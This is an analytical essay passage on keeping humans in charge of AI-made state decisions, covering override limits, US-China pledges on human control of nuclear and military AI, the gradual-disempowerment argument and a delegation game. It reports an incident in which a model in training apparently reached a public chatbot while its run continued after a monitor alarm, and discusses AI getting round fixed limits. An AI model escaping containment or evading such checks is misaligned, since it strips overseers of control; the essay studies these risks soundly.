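The most obvious safeguard is to let people overrule the AI. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that some decisions form a "non-delegable core", for which a human must remain answerable however capable the system is. They also doubt that a formal human presence is enough to secure accountability. A governor who countersigned the AI's rate every month without being able to judge it would be little more than formally answerable.

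A veto also has to work quickly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model, in training and supposedly offline, reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. A central bank's decision could move markets around the world in that time.

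Under Rost's useful standard, an override must not require abilities that its users lack. Fixed limits come closest to meeting it. Parliament could require the rate to stay between 0% and 8% and to change by no more than half a point per meeting. It could also forbid the AI to communicate anything except the number, so that the AI could not persuade anybody. A clerk could enforce these rules without knowing any economics, and they would hold whatever the AI was thinking, provided it could not get round them.

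The limits would also block some good decisions. In November 2008, as the financial crisis spread, the Bank of England cut its interest rate by 1.5 percentage points at a single meeting. Parliament would probably want an exception for emergencies like that one, and would then have to decide, without asking the AI, whether an emergency existed.

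## Whether norms of human rule survive competition between states

A government that limits what AI may decide has to consider rivals that don't. If one country prospered after letting AI plan its budgets, negotiate its treaties and command its drones, its neighbours would have reason to copy it, whatever their citizens thought about who should rule. But rivals have agreed on at least one limit on AI. The United States and China both accept that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

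### The agreement on nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). A briefing transcript at The American Presidency Project describes this as the first such statement by the two countries. Neither country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the principle straightforward and "a good place to start".

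Later statements cover more but commit the two sides to little. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The Chinese account says that AI must remain under human control, while the American account announces a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

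Xi met Donald Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to settle which actions count as major.

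In June 2026 US Senator Mark Kelly tried to write something similar into law. He introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress had passed neither by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

Nuclear states are also warier of detailed commitments than of a one-sentence principle. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution and that these states objected to vague wording that might restrict military development. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, but the objection is plausible.

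### What the norm leaves out

The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the information used to make it. Suppose a radar-monitoring AI reports 40 incoming missiles, a second AI recommends immediate retaliation, and the president has six minutes to decide. If the president orders the strike, a human has made the decision, but everything the president knew about the attack came from machines. War on the Rocks warns that AI could invent intelligence or favour escalation, and says a false AI-generated report nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

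The US and China also have no common definition of human control. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University calls for one, because otherwise each country could use the same words to justify a different level of autonomy.

Checking compliance would be very hard. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, but satellite images can't show whether an officer or a program authorises a launch. Inspectors could read the software, but it could be changed after they left. Some experts want physical barriers, such as launch systems that need two mechanical keys and data links that carry information in only one direction. Inspectors could examine this hardware without reading secret code, if governments gave them access. They still couldn't tell whether the people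 turning the keys had thought about the decision first.

States sometimes break promises that nobody can check. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and then ran a very large secret programme to make them.

Neither country gives up much by keeping the nuclear promise. Both have submarines that could retaliate even after a devastating attack, so responding a minute faster would help them little. A mistaken launch could kill hundreds of millions of people. In September 1983 a Soviet computer reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false. Leaders also have a personal reason to keep the launch decision for themselves, since it is the greatest power they hold.

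Fear of a rival has pushed towards automation even in the control of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union worried that a surprise attack might kill its leaders before they could order a response, so it built a system called Perimeter that would let officers in a bunker launch the missiles instead. The designers reportedly considered leaving out the officers, but the Soviet leadership kept them.

Governments have much weaker reasons to keep AI out of most of their other work. A finance ministry makes thousands of decisions a week, can reverse most of its mistakes, and would benefit every day from making decisions faster and better. The nuclear norm is good evidence that rivals can agree when both fear the same accident, but it gives little reason to expect that people would keep control of a budget.

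### States that no longer need their people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest argument that human control would not last. They start with two reasons governments serve their citizens. Citizens vote, sue and protest, and governments need them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. They suspect that the second reason matters more than it seems to, because nobody has ever seen a state that didn't need its citizens.

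Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for 11 years, raising money in ways that didn't need its consent. He summoned Parliament in 1640 because he couldn't pay for a war against the Scots. Later governments also needed literate workers and willing soldiers, which gave them reason to build schools and extend political rights.

AI could gradually remove this need. If machines did most of the work, taxes would come mainly from AI companies' profits instead of people's wages. If machines did the policing and fighting, a government would have less reason to fear soldiers refusing orders. That change could also make a coup easier. Elections could continue throughout, and politicians would still pass the laws, but they would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant.

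Competition makes the process hard to stop because a state that insists on human planners and officers could fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think limits on AI will fail unless many countries adopt them. Otherwise, the strongest economies might end up in the states whose people have the least power. This could happen even if no AI seeks power and no leader plans it.

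Some remedies could make things worse. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone a generous income. People could live well, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. A minister could try to silence critics by threatening to stop their payments, and the critics would have nothing to withhold in return.

The main evidence comes from rentier states, which rely largely on income from oil or similar sources. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to care about citizens. It also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. Saudis receive many benefits from the state but can't vote out the people who provide them.

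Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norwegians still work, pay high taxes and serve in the army, so their government has always depended on them. An economy run by AI could make a government more independent of its people than even oil states have been, since oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

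Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes the related argument that elites would have reason to dismantle public education and other reforms once they no longer needed workers. He presents this as a tail risk, an extreme outcome that may be unlikely.

### Who would lose power

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on coups, disputes much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that people would still own the AI, so its earnings would go to them. He adds that if AI systems somehow earned money for themselves, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

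Defenders of the argument can answer that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings to a corrupt government can earn more, but someone who lives on shares in an economy with no use for her work may not recover.

Davidson's main objection is that leaders would notice they were losing power. A few dozen people run the most important governments and AI companies. If AI systems are aligned, meaning they do what people want, these leaders could ask for an honest forecast and act on it. He accepts that most people might lose power to a small elite, but he doesn't see how the elite would lose it too. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

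This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. But it doesn't show that democracy would survive, because humans would still rule even if power passed from 300 million citizens to 50 of them.

Davidson also thinks the process would be slow enough to correct, and agrees with the blogger Matthew Adelstein that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good. But by the time citizens want to object, they may have less power to do so. For example, a general strike can bring down a government only while that government needs workers.

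### Two states and a choice

Davidson expects the leading countries to be able to cooperate because they are few and deal with each other repeatedly. A simple game shows what cooperation would take. Two states each choose whether to keep people in charge of important decisions or delegate them to AI. The invented, illustrative numbers below combine a state's security with the value of self-government, and higher is better. State A's result comes first in each pair.

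| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by delegating to AI whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps people in charge, and 1 instead of 0 if B delegates. B faces the same choice, so both delegate and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept people in charge. Both give up self-government, and neither gains an advantage over the other.

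This can change if delegation becomes less attractive. The next table gives A's results when its leader faces a penalty at home for delegating, such as losing office, or when AI might make a damaging mistake. A 10% chance of a mistake that lowers A's result by 20 lowers its expected result by 2.

| A's choice | If B keeps people in charge | If B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people in charge | 3 | 0 |
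| Delegate, with no added cost | 4 | 1 |
| Delegate, with a penalty of 2 at home | 2 | −1 |
| Delegate, with a 10% chance of losing 20 | 2 | −1 |
| Delegate, with a 2% chance of losing 20 | 3.6 | 0.6 |

With an added cost of 2, A keeps people in charge whatever B does. If both states face that cost, both get 3.

A penalty for delegation in only one state doesn't help that state much. If A's voters punish delegation and B's don't, A gets 0 and B gets 4. A's government could then accurately tell voters that scrapping the penalty would raise A's result from 0 to 1. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this situation.

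The risk of AI error restrains both states more evenly, because it affects both without enforcement. But this restraint weakens as AI improves. When the chance of a mistake drops from 10% to 2%, delegating becomes worthwhile again. The nuclear norm can survive much greater improvement because the possible loss is so large. Even a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 is an expected loss of 10.

Verification works differently, because it lets each state make its restraint depend on the other's. Suppose the game repeats every year and both states agree to keep people in charge. If A cheats, it gets 4 a year until B finds out after $k$ years. B then delegates too, and both get 1 from then on. Let $\delta$ be how much A's leader values each year compared with the one before it. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

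$$4(1-\delta^k) + \delta^k \leq 3, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta^k \geq \tfrac{1}{3}$$

A leader with $\delta = 0.8$ will keep the agreement if B would discover cheating within four years. If the leader's $\delta$ is 0.5, perhaps because a war or an election is close, B would have to discover it within one year. Faster detection helps, but B would have to detect who really makes A's decisions, and A's ministers could go on signing them even if an AI made them. Open democracies would be easier to check than closed states, so they might worry that only their rivals could cheat safely.

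This calculation also assumes that B can catch up once it discovers the cheating. If a few years' lead in AI brought permanent dominance, B's threat would be empty. Trump appears to see the race this way. "Whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins," he said on 20 November. In September he said the United States was at least a year ahead of China and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

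The game's biggest simplification is that it treats a state as one person. A leader might want obedient AI officials even without a foreign rival, but would be much less eager to delegate his own decisions. Competition may therefore lead states to replace civil servants with AI long before it threatens presidents, unless a rival's AI makes presidential decisions noticeably better.

### The king who signs

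An office can survive for centuries after losing its power. Britain's king still opens Parliament and appoints prime ministers, but by convention he acts on ministers' advice, and ministers write the speech in which he reads out the government's plans. Walter Bagehot, who described this arrangement in 1867, said the monarch kept the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn.

In August 2019 Elizabeth II approved Boris Johnson's request to suspend Parliament for five weeks. The Supreme Court ruled a month later that the suspension was unlawful. Few blamed the queen, because people understood that she hadn't really made the decision. A president who always followed an AI could be in the same position, except that voters might still think the president was deciding.

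*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) applies to AI an older version of this idea, in which the ruler keeps the throne and its rituals while control passes to the secretariat. One of its examples is an automated system that demanded repayments from welfare recipients, which appears to be Australia's Robodebt scheme. The paper argues that the system kept the cabinet from seeing the harm it was doing. That is only partly convincing, because journalists were reporting wrongful debts in early 2017 and the scheme ran until late 2019, so ministers could have found out if they wanted to.

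The comparison with monarchy fails in an important way because British citizens gained more control over their government as monarchs lost power. Ministers who answered to Parliament took over, and more and more people could vote in parliamentary elections. If power moved from elected leaders to AI, voters would lose control unless they could direct the AI in some other way. Japan before 1868 is a closer match. For most of the previous seven centuries, emperors kept their court and ceremonies while shoguns, who were unelected military rulers, governed.

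Monarchs didn't lose their power quietly, either. People knowingly fought over who should rule. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. The later stages were more gradual. William IV was the last king to dismiss a government, in 1834. The ministers he dismissed were back within six months, and kings mostly stopped trying to dismiss governments after that.

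An office with little formal power can still be useful. When soldiers stormed Spain's parliament in 1981, King Juan Carlos went on television in uniform and ordered the army to obey the elected government. The officers still listened to him, and the coup collapsed. A human president could play a similar role if an AI government went wrong, provided that the people or machines controlling the weapons obeyed.

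### Jobs that people want a human to do

One hopeful forecast is that some jobs will stay human because people want humans to do them. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but people still prefer to watch other people play. Political leadership looks like one of these jobs. Mourners at a state funeral want a president who can grieve, and sending a human president to the funeral doesn't put a country at a disadvantage against its rivals.

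But people may care only about the part of a job they see. A diner who wants a human waiter might not mind if a machine planned the menu and ordered the fish. A human president who delivered an AI's decisions warmly and in person could likewise satisfy many voters. Their preference for a human would then keep a human in office without stopping the AI from making the decisions. Britain's monarchy survives in this way, because many people who enjoy seeing the king open Parliament would be alarmed if he wrote the speech himself instead of reading the government's.

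People want jurors, by contrast, to reach the verdict themselves. A defendant would feel cheated if 12 citizens read out a verdict that a machine had reached. If voters think of leaders as they think of jurors, they will punish a leader who only signs a machine's decisions, and that punishment would act like the penalty in the game. But voters would first need to find out, and their country's rivals would need to face similar pressure.

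### How fast governments change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that change will be slower. They distinguish what AI can do from how quickly organisations adopt it, and expect adoption to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. On this view, people will have time to build controls, and much of their work will be supervising AI.

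Some evidence suggests that governments adopt AI slowly. Civil servants work with old software, strict procurement rules and unions, and the American executive branch had automated little of its most sensitive work by late 2026. Slow adoption gives people time, but it doesn't determine how they use it. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe is also gradual, so a government could still lose control of its decisions over 40 years.

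Jedlička (2026) replies to them more directly in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes AI's dangers worse but leave out the conflict and resistance that would push the other way. People also react to what they expect. Customers who think a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and citizens who think AI will take over could organise against it long before it could do so.

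There were signs of this in November 2026. American voters in both parties had opposed unlimited data centre construction in the midterm elections, and Trump, who had long resisted regulation, announced "joint guardrails" with China, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). He gave no details. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, though his company is racing to build more capable systems.

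Jedlička is probably right that people will resist a gradual loss of power. But resistance that succeeds in only some countries might not be enough, and he expects different political systems to adopt AI at different speeds.

War is the hardest test for anyone who relies on institutions changing slowly. Governments at war do in months what they would otherwise debate for years, and some of the changes last. In 1943 the United States began withholding income tax from most workers' wages to pay for the Second World War, and it still does. A country that let AI run its supply lines, and then its economy, to avoid losing a war might also find it convenient to continue after the war ended.
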